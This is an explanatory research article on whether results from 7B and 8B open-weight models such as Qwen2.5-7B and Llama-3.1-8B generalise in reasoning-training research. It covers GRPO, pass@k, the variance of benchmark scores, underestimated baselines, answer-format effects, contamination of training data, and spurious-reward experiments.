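# Can 7B and 8B open-weight models represent language models at large in reasoning research?

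## Why do researchers study 7B and 8B models, and what would make them representative?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In recent years developers have also trained these models to reason, which here means writing out lengthy working before giving an answer, mostly in mathematics and programming. Much of the published research on how that training works uses a handful of small models that anyone can download. Two that appear often are Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024.

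The papers tend to draw conclusions about language models in general. Researchers study small models to learn about other models, roughly as biologists study mice to learn about mammals. Mice are good stand-ins for only some questions. Similarly, whether a result from Qwen2.5-7B holds for another developer's model, a model fifty times the size, or the systems behind commercial chatbots depends on the kind of result.

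### What "7B" counts

A 7B model has seven billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, which fits easily on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training needs far more memory, for gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7B model and 1,120 for a 70B model. Nvidia's H100, a standard GPU for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A machine with eight H100s can therefore train a 7B model in full, but not a 70B model without memory-saving techniques.

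A model's parameter count doesn't always show how much computation it does per token. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, as Lambert and Brand note in *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how widely people use open models. A "larger" model can therefore be one that has more parameters in total or one that uses more of them per token.

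### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Many developers then add mid-training, a later stage on selected data that often leans towards mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but won't reliably follow a request. To make it follow requests, developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and the resulting model usually has "Instruct" in its name. Reasoning training can start from either version, so training Qwen2.5-7B and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are different experiments.

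*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a very large model was trained to reason, from base model to finished product. The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked examples from people. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. The resulting model was called R1-Zero, and its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. So for the finished product, R1, the researchers began with a few thousand conversational examples and then ran reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from the result, kept the good ones, and used them to fine-tune the model again. A final stage of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

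DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on the large model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. A small "reasoning model" may therefore have gone through reinforcement learning itself or learned to imitate a bigger model that did, and findings about one kind may not apply to the other.

### Weights, data and access

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, but its training data may not be public. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined eight open-weight families, including early versions of Qwen and Llama, and found that none had openly available pretraining data. Open-data models such as OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also come with that data, so researchers can search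 it for test questions. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen2.5, which makes contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) hard to rule out.

Closed models, including the most capable ones, stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders reach them through a website or a programming interface. Some developers sell limited fine-tuning. According to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's service as of June 2025 let a customer upload 512 megabytes of data, choose among three training methods, set a few options and view a few summary curves. The reinforcement method worked on only one model, which was already a reasoning model, so researchers couldn't use the service to study how reasoning training changes a base model.

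Researchers have scientific reasons to use open-weight models, beyond convenience. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that valid inference from an experiment often depends on information that only open-weight models provide. They also observe that the choice of model is "often left uninterrogated". The good reasons for choosing an open-weight model don't determine which one to choose.

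### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For chatbots, the score usually came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a simple check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a fixed reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer, and zero otherwise. For code, the check can run test cases. The training objective also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point.

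RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, but not which algorithm turns rewards into updates. *Tulu 3* used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains an extra network, the value function, to estimate how well an answer is going. Most of the small-model literature uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to a 7B model with a learned reward model. It drops the value function and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves one fewer copy of the model to keep in memory.

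With a right-or-wrong reward, one round of GRPO goes like this:

1. For a question $q$, the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.
2. The check gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer its advantage, $$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$
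4. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, within a limit.

In a group of 8 answers with 2 correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two positive advantages cancel the six smaller negative ones. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct. If only one of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about $+2.65$.

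The limit in step 4 works through a ratio. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $o_i$ under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift from a reference model, with weight $\beta$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a correct answer has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, the clipped term stops growing and the answer exerts no further pull. A wrong answer stops mattering once it has fallen to 0.8 of its old probability. At the very first update the two models are identical and every ratio is 1, so the clip only comes into play as further updates reuse the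 same batch of answers. DeepSeek-AI writes the ratio for a whole answer, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version that computes it token by token.

GRPO settings vary a great deal between laboratories, so two papers that both use GRPO can follow rather different procedures. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no drift penalty. For the first reinforcement stage of R1, DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which hardly restrains the update, and reported that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

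When every answer in a group is wrong, or every answer is right, all the rewards equal the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Pang and Wang, like many others, discard such groups.) With GRPO, a model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these differ from model to model. The same recipe on the same data can give one model family plenty to learn from and another almost nothing, which is reason enough to be careful with a result from a single family.

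### Pass@1, pass@k and the benchmarks

Researchers report the result of this training in two main ways. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$ this gives $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 will almost certainly find the answer at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.60, pass@1 increases twelvefold, while pass@64 only goes from 96% to nearly 100%. A user who wants one good answer cares about pass@1, while someone asking whether training lets the model solve new problems will look at pass@k for large $k$, often called coverage.

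The formula applies to one problem at a time, but a benchmark score averages over many problems with different values of $p$. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@64 scores. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 5%. If one has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@64 is 96%. If the other always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, its pass@64 stays at 5%.

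The formula also shows how often GRPO has a correct answer to learn from. With groups of 16, a question that the model solves 5% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 56% of groups, compared with about 15% for a question it solves 1% of the time. A modest difference in how often two base models answer correctly therefore becomes a large difference in how much training signal they receive.

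Two mathematics tests dominate this literature, MATH-500 and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). MATH-500 has 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and related subjects. AIME is a much harder contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems per paper, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers favour these tests in large part because numerical answers are easy to check automatically. AIME has two papers a year, so "AIME 2024" usually means 30 problems, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Small differences in AIME scores therefore mean little unless researchers average over many samples.

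### Why small models

Cost comes first. *Tulu 3* gives the bill for its final reinforcement-learning runs at three sizes, which makes for an unusually clean comparison:

| Model size | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| 70B | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| 405B | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |

Each row is a single run, and its GPU-hours are the product of the two columns before them. A study that compares four algorithms with three random seeds each needs twelve runs, or about 6,000 GPU-hours at 8B and 140,000 at 405B. Few university groups can afford the 405B study. Pang and Wang trained their 7B model in about a day on eight H100s, under 200 GPU-hours, so they could repeat the main experiment.

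Access to the weights is the other hard requirement, since GRPO changes the model's parameters. In the CSET study, Miller and colleagues collected 258 cases in which a paper used an open model in a way that needed its weights, and 67% of them involved fine-tuning. In the papers they collected on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but send prompts and study the replies.

Researchers also choose familiar models because the results are easier to compare. If two groups both start from Qwen2.5-7B and one ends up with a higher score, the difference probably comes from the method, or at least not from the starting model. Each new paper on a familiar model also adds baselines that later papers can reuse, which makes the model still more attractive. But those baselines share whatever is peculiar about that model, so even a hundred papers on Qwen2.5-7B would test their methods on only one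 base model.

Sometimes the choice is more deliberate. Pang and Wang, unusually, explain theirs at length. They wanted to see how a model's problem-solving strategy changes as problems get harder, using artificial puzzles in which the model works backwards from a small program's output to its possible inputs. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 91% of the ordinary puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 27.1%. The newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. Pang and Wang therefore dropped Llama as too weak for the question and Qwen3 as too strong.

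That's sensible experimental design, because a model that can't do the basic task has no strategy to lose. But they picked the model because it was in the right range to show the phenomenon, so the result is weak evidence of how common the phenomenon is. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) tests only the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and lists this among its limitations.

### How dominant are Qwen and Llama?

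Measured by downloads, 7B and 8B models are very representative of open language models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for 33.8% of all downloads, more than any other size class, and models under 10 billion accounted for about three quarters. By March 2026, the Qwen family had 942.1 million cumulative downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Within the 7–9B class, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the most downloads in May 2026, with 152.4 million, followed by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 133.8 million. Each had more than twice as many as the third model. Both were well over a year old by then, and Qwen3-8B, the successor to Qwen2.5-7B, had 63 million.

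Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, the modified versions that users upload after training a model further. Making a derivative is closer to what a researcher does with a model. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Download counts are an imprecise measure of how much a model is used in experiments. Hugging Face registers a download whenever any program requests a model's files, so an automated software test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year without contributing to research. The counts can also understate use. A company or laboratory that downloads a model once and keeps a local copy counts once, however much it uses the model, and Chinese users often go to a different site, ModelScope. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open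 models*, a newsletter article built on an earlier round of the same data, calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available. The noise is probably worst for small models, since automated tests tend to load those.

Counting papers instead of downloads excludes bots but has other problems. The CSET sample has 108 papers on Llama-2 and Llama-3, 66 on Mistral (a French family), 49 on the old GPT-2, and only 17 on Qwen. The low Qwen count is compatible with the download figures because the sample includes only families released by April 2024, before Qwen2.5 existed. Miller and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for each model's name and reviewed at most the 100 most cited papers per family. Their study is good evidence of what researchers do with open weights, but poor evidence of which models they use today.

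Searching for model names also picks up papers that mention a model without running it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, estimated that citation counts overstate the adoption of AI models in science by 160%. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, separated use from mention by running classifiers over the full text of 21 million articles. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. Among papers that used several families, 62.1% included Qwen and 41.3% Llama.

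Qwen now ranks first and Llama second among open-weight families in the download, derivative and full-text counts, so this order is fairly safe to assume. But Dunivin's figures cover all of science, including work that only uses a model to sort documents, and they don't separate models of different sizes within a family. None of these studies counted what share of RLVR experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B. It is reasonable to infer from the popularity figures and the papers themselves that the share is large, but an exact percentage would be a guess.

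### Three inferences and five kinds of claim

A paper on Qwen2.5-7B can support conclusions about three other kinds of model. The closest are models of about the same size from other families, such as Llama-3.1-8B. They use roughly the same amount of computation per token but differ in pretraining data and earlier tuning. Those differences can matter a lot, as in the puzzle experiment above, where models of similar size reached 91% and 27% on the same task. Models of another size in the same family, such as Qwen2.5-72B, share most of the data but differ in capacity. Closed frontier systems differ in both data and capacity, and have far more computation behind them. Outsiders don't know how these systems were trained and can't rerun the experiment on them to check whether the result holds.

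These inferences can fail separately. A result might hold for every family at 7B and disappear at 70B, or hold at every size of Qwen but in no other family. Testing a second family therefore gives little evidence about size, and testing a larger Qwen gives little evidence about Llama.

What a paper claims also matters. Some papers claim only that an effect exists. Pang and Wang found that a model can learn a sound strategy in training and then abandon it on harder problems. The share of answers that derived the solution step by step fell from 85% on familiar puzzles to below 50% on the three harder test sets. One model is enough to show that this can happen, but showing that it usually does, as "RLVR causes strategy collapse" would imply, requires results from several model families.

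A claim about mechanism is an explanation of how an effect comes about. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved its 7B model's majority-vote accuracy over many samples but not its pass@k. Its explanation was that training had made correct answers more likely when they were already among the model's probable outputs, without adding to its underlying ability. This explanation can apply to another model only if that model's probable outputs also included correct answers before training. A matching rise in score wouldn't prove that it applies, because two models can improve for different reasons. Some Qwen models improve even under spurious rewards, which carry little or no information about correctness.

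Engineers most want a ranking of methods from small experiments. The scores can change with model size as long as the order stays the same. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, found that GRPO beat a simpler method on a 1.3B model, where the simpler method trains only on the model's own correct answers. But the order may also change with size. In the same paper, mixing code and mathematics in one stage of pretraining gave worse results on mathematics without tools than training on code first and mathematics afterwards. The paper suggests that a 1.3B model may be too small to absorb both at once. If so, a bigger model could reverse the ranking. GRPO itself is an encouraging case, since it was used on a 7B model in early 2024 and worked on a 671B model a year later. However, people remember GRPO because it worked, and fewer papers are written about methods that failed to scale.

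A stand-in model has to meet stricter requirements when researchers want to estimate the size of a gain. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that 62-point gain is for one base model, on one test, after one amount of training. A model that started at 60% could gain at most 40 points, whatever the method. To predict another model's gain from R1-Zero's, a researcher needs either a very similar starting point or a fitted curve that relates gain to model size and training.

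The last kind of claim is about ceilings, the points where improvement stops. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning left pass@k flat, which suggests that it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't help it solve new ones. But the paper says its set-up may be the cause, since it drew questions only from the earlier tuning data and used a simple method of sampling answers. A ceiling seen at 7B might come from reinforcement learning in general, from that particular recipe, or from the limits of what a 7B base model can solve in 64 tries, and an experiment with one model and one recipe can't distinguish between these explanations.

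## Are the gains reported for small models real?

Every claim about a training method rests on at least two scores, one from before training and one from after. If the difference comes from luck or the test setup, there is no gain to carry over to other models. When researchers re-tested published small models, several well-known gains shrank or vanished. Gains from training a base model held up much better.

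### How much scores vary by chance

If a model has probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, its score has a standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy on AIME 2024's 30 questions is 40%, the standard error of one run is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/30} \approx 0.089$, or about 9 points, so any score between 22% and 58% would be unsurprising. On MATH-500, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of only $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500} \approx 0.020$, or 2 points. A 5-point gain measured from single runs is therefore some evidence of improvement on MATH-500 but almost none on AIME.

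The formula accounts for chance in both which questions appear on the test and which answers the model samples. Rerunning the test with a new random seed (the number that starts off the sampling) changes only the answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill-1.5B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, on AIME 2024 with ten seeds. Its accuracy averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula gives 8.3 points at that accuracy. Reruns vary less because the model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never.

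Averaging ten runs cuts the 4.8 points of variation between runs to $4.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.5$, but it doesn't reduce the nearly 7 points that come from the choice of questions. Some of that error cancels when two models are tested on the same questions, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score is as a measure of mathematical ability.

### Re-testing published models

A small model's score can vary with the random seed, the sampling temperature and the hardware. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5B and 7B, scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. On five computing clusters with different GPUs, the score of one 1.5B model varied by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Published papers also used very different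 settings. DeepSeek allowed R1-Distill 32,768 tokens per answer and averaged 64 answers per question, while Oat-Zero's developers allowed 3,000 tokens and took a single answer.

So the researchers re-tested published models under one set of rules. They used ten seeds for AIME and for AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier American contest), three seeds for MATH-500 and two other tests, and the best temperature they could find for each model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later ran a similar exercise with 32 runs. Both groups tested three models that other developers had made by applying more reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. The AIME 2024 scores, in percent, were:

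| Model | Developers' reported score | Re-test, 10 runs | Re-test, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's reported score is 18 points above the re-tested starting point, but its ten-run average is only one point above it. The reported score is more than three standard deviations above that average, so a lucky seed probably isn't the whole explanation. Different settings may have contributed, and so may picking the best of several saved versions of the model. Tu and colleagues caution that some of the gaps they report reflect different metrics and sampling settings as well as real differences between models.

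DeepScaleR did improve on the model it was trained from, by about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. With ten runs per model, the standard error of the AIME 2024 difference is about 2.6 points, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged DeepScaleR the only model in this group with robust gains across the tests. Two others, FastCuRL and II-Thought, improved modestly on AIME 2024 but did not improve significantly on AIME 2025.

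It is less clear whether STILL-3 improved. *A Sober Look* classes it as no significant improvement, yet its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is also about 2.6 standard errors. On AIME 2025 the lead was only 1.7 points, and the 32-run re-test put its 2024 score closer to the starting model's. *A Sober Look* also has a chart in which most of the 1.5B gains fall within the range of R1-Distill's single runs. The chart is good evidence that one run can't detect such gains, but ten-run averages are about three times as precise, and a real gain of a few points could fall within that range.

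Results were much better when reinforcement learning started from a base model, and the gains were too large to plausibly be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical pretraining, scored 64.3% on MATH-500. Three models that different groups trained from it scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, with standard deviations below 2 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6% to 77.9% with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe and to 83.9% with the Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe.

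These gains look less impressive beside the scores of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned models, 82.9% for the Math version and 77.1% for the general one. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, beating the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six tests. Two of the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but none clearly improved on AIME 2025, where they scored 7.8% to 10.7% against a baseline of 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. AIME 2025 may also have had too few questions that these models could solve for an improvement to show.

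Both re-tests used models that were already trained, usually one per recipe. Running a trained model ten times measures the random variation in its answers but not the variation between training runs. DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but showing that its recipe reliably produces such a model would require repeating the training several times. This matters most when ranking methods, because one lucky training run can put the wrong recipe first.

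### Baselines that were too low

A gain can also look large because the baseline, the score reported for the untrained model, is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers. They compared each paper's baseline with the score in Alibaba's releases or in *A Sober Look*. (Prabhu worked on both critiques, so they aren't fully independent.) Most of the seven papers understated the baseline so much that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the corrected baseline.

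The likely causes were answers in a format the checker couldn't read, badly chosen sampling temperatures, different limits on answer length, and prompts without worked examples. Fixing any of these raises the score without changing the model's parameters.

Two of the audited papers show how much the baseline matters. *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on a single problem. The MATH-500 scores below are in percent, and the re-measured baselines come from *A Sober Look*.

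| Training | Reported baseline | Re-measured baseline | Reported score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | about 49 | 64.3 | about 78 |
| 7B, random rewards | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |

With the re-measured baselines, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29 points to about 14, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21 to about 6. The gain from training on one problem falls from 38 to 22.

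Two other reinforcement-learning papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, support the higher 7B baseline, reporting 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model. Alibaba's own figure of 55.4% is lower, but it isn't directly comparable because it comes from the full MATH test set, with four worked examples in the prompt.

The subtraction is less secure, because the baseline and the trained score come from different test set-ups. The better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the original gain could be about right. When a reader raised this objection, the auditors agreed that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker criticism than saying the conclusions were wrong. They added that, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released, so outsiders couldn't run the direct comparison. Chandak and colleagues also concede that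 it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model tested without worked examples to a baseline tested with them. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

Because the weights are public, Hochlehnert and colleagues could test Oat-Zero and its starting points in the same way. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 64.3% to 79.4% at 7B and from 51.7% to 73.5% at 1.5B, so training with correct rewards can produce substantial gains. The 1.5B score is almost identical to the 73.6% reported for training on one problem, and close to the 74.7% of Alibaba's instruction-tuned 1.5B model. That would make sense if all three procedures mostly brought out what the base model could already do, although the one-problem score comes from a different set-up.

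### Prompts and answer formats

An automatic checker has to find the final answer before it can mark it. A model that solves a problem but writes the result in the wrong place usually gets zero. If a model's answers are correct with probability $a$, and the checker can read a share $f$ of them, then (assuming the two are unrelated) the measured score is

$$\text{score} = f \times a.$$

A base model with $a = 0.65$ and $f = 0.75$ scores 49%. If training teaches it to use the right format every time, its score rises to 65%, even though its mathematics hasn't improved.

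GRPO is very good at teaching a model to format its answers, because a correct answer in an unreadable format earns the same zero reward as a wrong one. Correct formatting also matters for every question in the dataset, whereas a new mathematical technique might help with only a few.

The problem also occurs in larger models. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, used a GRPO variant called DAPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The usual prompt for this recipe asks for the result after the word "Answer:", but Qwen's base models tend to put it inside `\boxed{}`, as many mathematical documents do. The team found that the mismatch caused "significant syntactic friction" and that reasoning was noticeably more stable when the prompt matched the format the model already knew. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning with the "Answer:" prompt is therefore probably the model learning where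 to put the answer.

Giving both models the same prompt can still put one at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do best with a mathematical prompt and their own chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can do better with no template. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the best settings for each model separately. They also recommend using a checker that accepts equivalent ways of writing an answer.

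A gain in formatting is useful to anyone who needs readable answers, but it is a poor guide to other models, because a model that already formats its answers correctly can't improve in the same way.

### Overlap between training problems and tests

Training on test questions can also raise a score. Reinforcement-learning datasets are prone to this because their makers keep recombining older collections, so a test question in one collection can easily spread to many others. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million training problems to 20 original sources.

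Estimates of the overlap differ widely. Huang and colleagues counted 36,148 leaked items, about 2.5% of the total. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, flagged 1,314 of the 1,673,514 items in sixteen mathematics datasets, or 0.079%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. Huang's team checked against 14, including some that dataset makers had added outright to their training data, while Xin checked against six, including MATH-500 and four sets of AIME and AMC questions.

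The matching rule also makes a big difference. Xin applied eight rules to the same data. Some looked for identical or overlapping text, and others compared embeddings, numerical representations in which texts with similar meanings are close together. The rule behind the 1,314 figure asked a language model to judge doubtful cases. Two reviewers then checked a sample of 80 suspicious items without knowing which rules had flagged them:

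| Rule | Items flagged in all 16 datasets | Wrongly flagged, among sampled items |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 82 | none flagged in sample |
| Overlapping wording | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90, or overlapping wording | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.80, or overlapping wording | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| Language-model judge | 1,314 | 0 of 6 (1 unresolved) |

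These samples are small, but they clearly show that the loosest rule mostly flags problems that resemble a test question without being the same. Identical-text matching instead misses real overlaps. In a separate check on three datasets that Xin had set aside, it found only 7% of the overlaps that the reviewers confirmed.

A low contamination rate can still be serious if the test is short. A training set of 17,000 problems that included 20 questions from one year's AIME would be only about 0.1% contaminated, but it would contain two thirds of that year's test.

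Xin trained no models, so the audit can't show how much the overlap raises scores. Huang and colleagues tested this by training 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 base models on two popular datasets, with and without the leaked items. In all four comparisons, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 0.2 to 1.7 points higher without the leaked items. The score on MATH-500, which the average leaves out, was 0.6 to 1.7 points lower in three of the four. These differences are too small to show that cleaning the data helps, but they make it unlikely that leaked reinforcement-learning data explains most of the gains from training on these datasets. The base models may already have been trained on some of the test questions, since *The Hidden Costs* and *Reasoning or Memorization?* both point to leakage into Qwen's pretraining data.

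A more dramatic case is Olmo 3, whose training data is open to outsiders. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in the reinforcement-learning data for the Instruct model. The Olmo team had reported scores on this test and has since fixed the error. To estimate the effect of such copies, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B Olmo model on half of ZebraLogic, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the half the model hadn't seen. This was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning on the same copies might have had a different effect.

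The same study found that reworded test questions in training data can also raise scores. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, fine-tuning on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were artificial rewordings of test questions raised scores on other MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points. Standard filters miss most reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published methods on the naturally occurring duplicates they had found for two programming tests, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

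This complicates Xin's results. Xin treats a problem with the same template as a test question but different numbers as distinct, and so considers removing it a mistake. Spiesberger's team defines duplicates more broadly, counting any training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Such an item might be good training material for someone who wants a model to solve that type of problem, but it can inflate the result for a researcher testing whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning in general.

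### Which faults depend on size?

Most of these faults would affect a model of any size. The standard error depends on the number of questions and the accuracy, so a 400B model that scores 40% on AIME has the same 9-point error as a 7B model with the same score. Leaked questions can also inflate a large model's score, and using a larger model does not fix a bad baseline.

*The Hidden Costs* also re-tested a few larger models, and their scores changed little. On AIME 2024, AceReason-Nemotron-14B went from a reported 78.6% to 77.3%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B from 50.0% to 51.6%. But both reported scores were already averages of 32 or 64 runs, so better reporting may explain the agreement as well as size does. Averaging doesn't always prevent a drop, since Polaris-7B's score fell from 72.6% to 66.5% even though the reported figure was also an average of 32 runs.

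Small models do have some problems of their own. Training them takes little compute, so many groups try many recipes, which makes it more likely that a lucky result will appear and attract attention. The smallest base models can also be so bad at following the test's instructions that their scores mean little. In *A Sober Look*, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. At 7B, the corresponding scores were 64.6% and 77.1%. Training the 1.5B base model could therefore produce an enormous gain just by teaching it to follow the test's instructions, while the same training would have far less to fix at 7B.

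## Do results on Qwen2.5 hold for Llama, OLMo and Gemma?

The most convincing gains in the re-tests came from training Qwen base models. Llama and OLMo models can improve when training rewards correct answers, but they mostly don't improve with the weak or meaningless rewards that improve Qwen2.5. Training on mathematics can also have opposite side effects in different model families.

### Ten models and six training signals

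Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO and varied the rule that decides which answers earn a reward. Four were Qwen2.5 models (general and mathematical versions, at 1.5B and 7B), four were Llama models of 3B and 8B, and two were versions of OLMo2-7B. The main runs lasted 300 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, every signal worked:

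| Training signal | Which answers earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| One problem | Correct answers to a single problem, used throughout training | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | Those that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
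| Coin flip | Each answer with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something inside `\boxed{}` | 13.8 |

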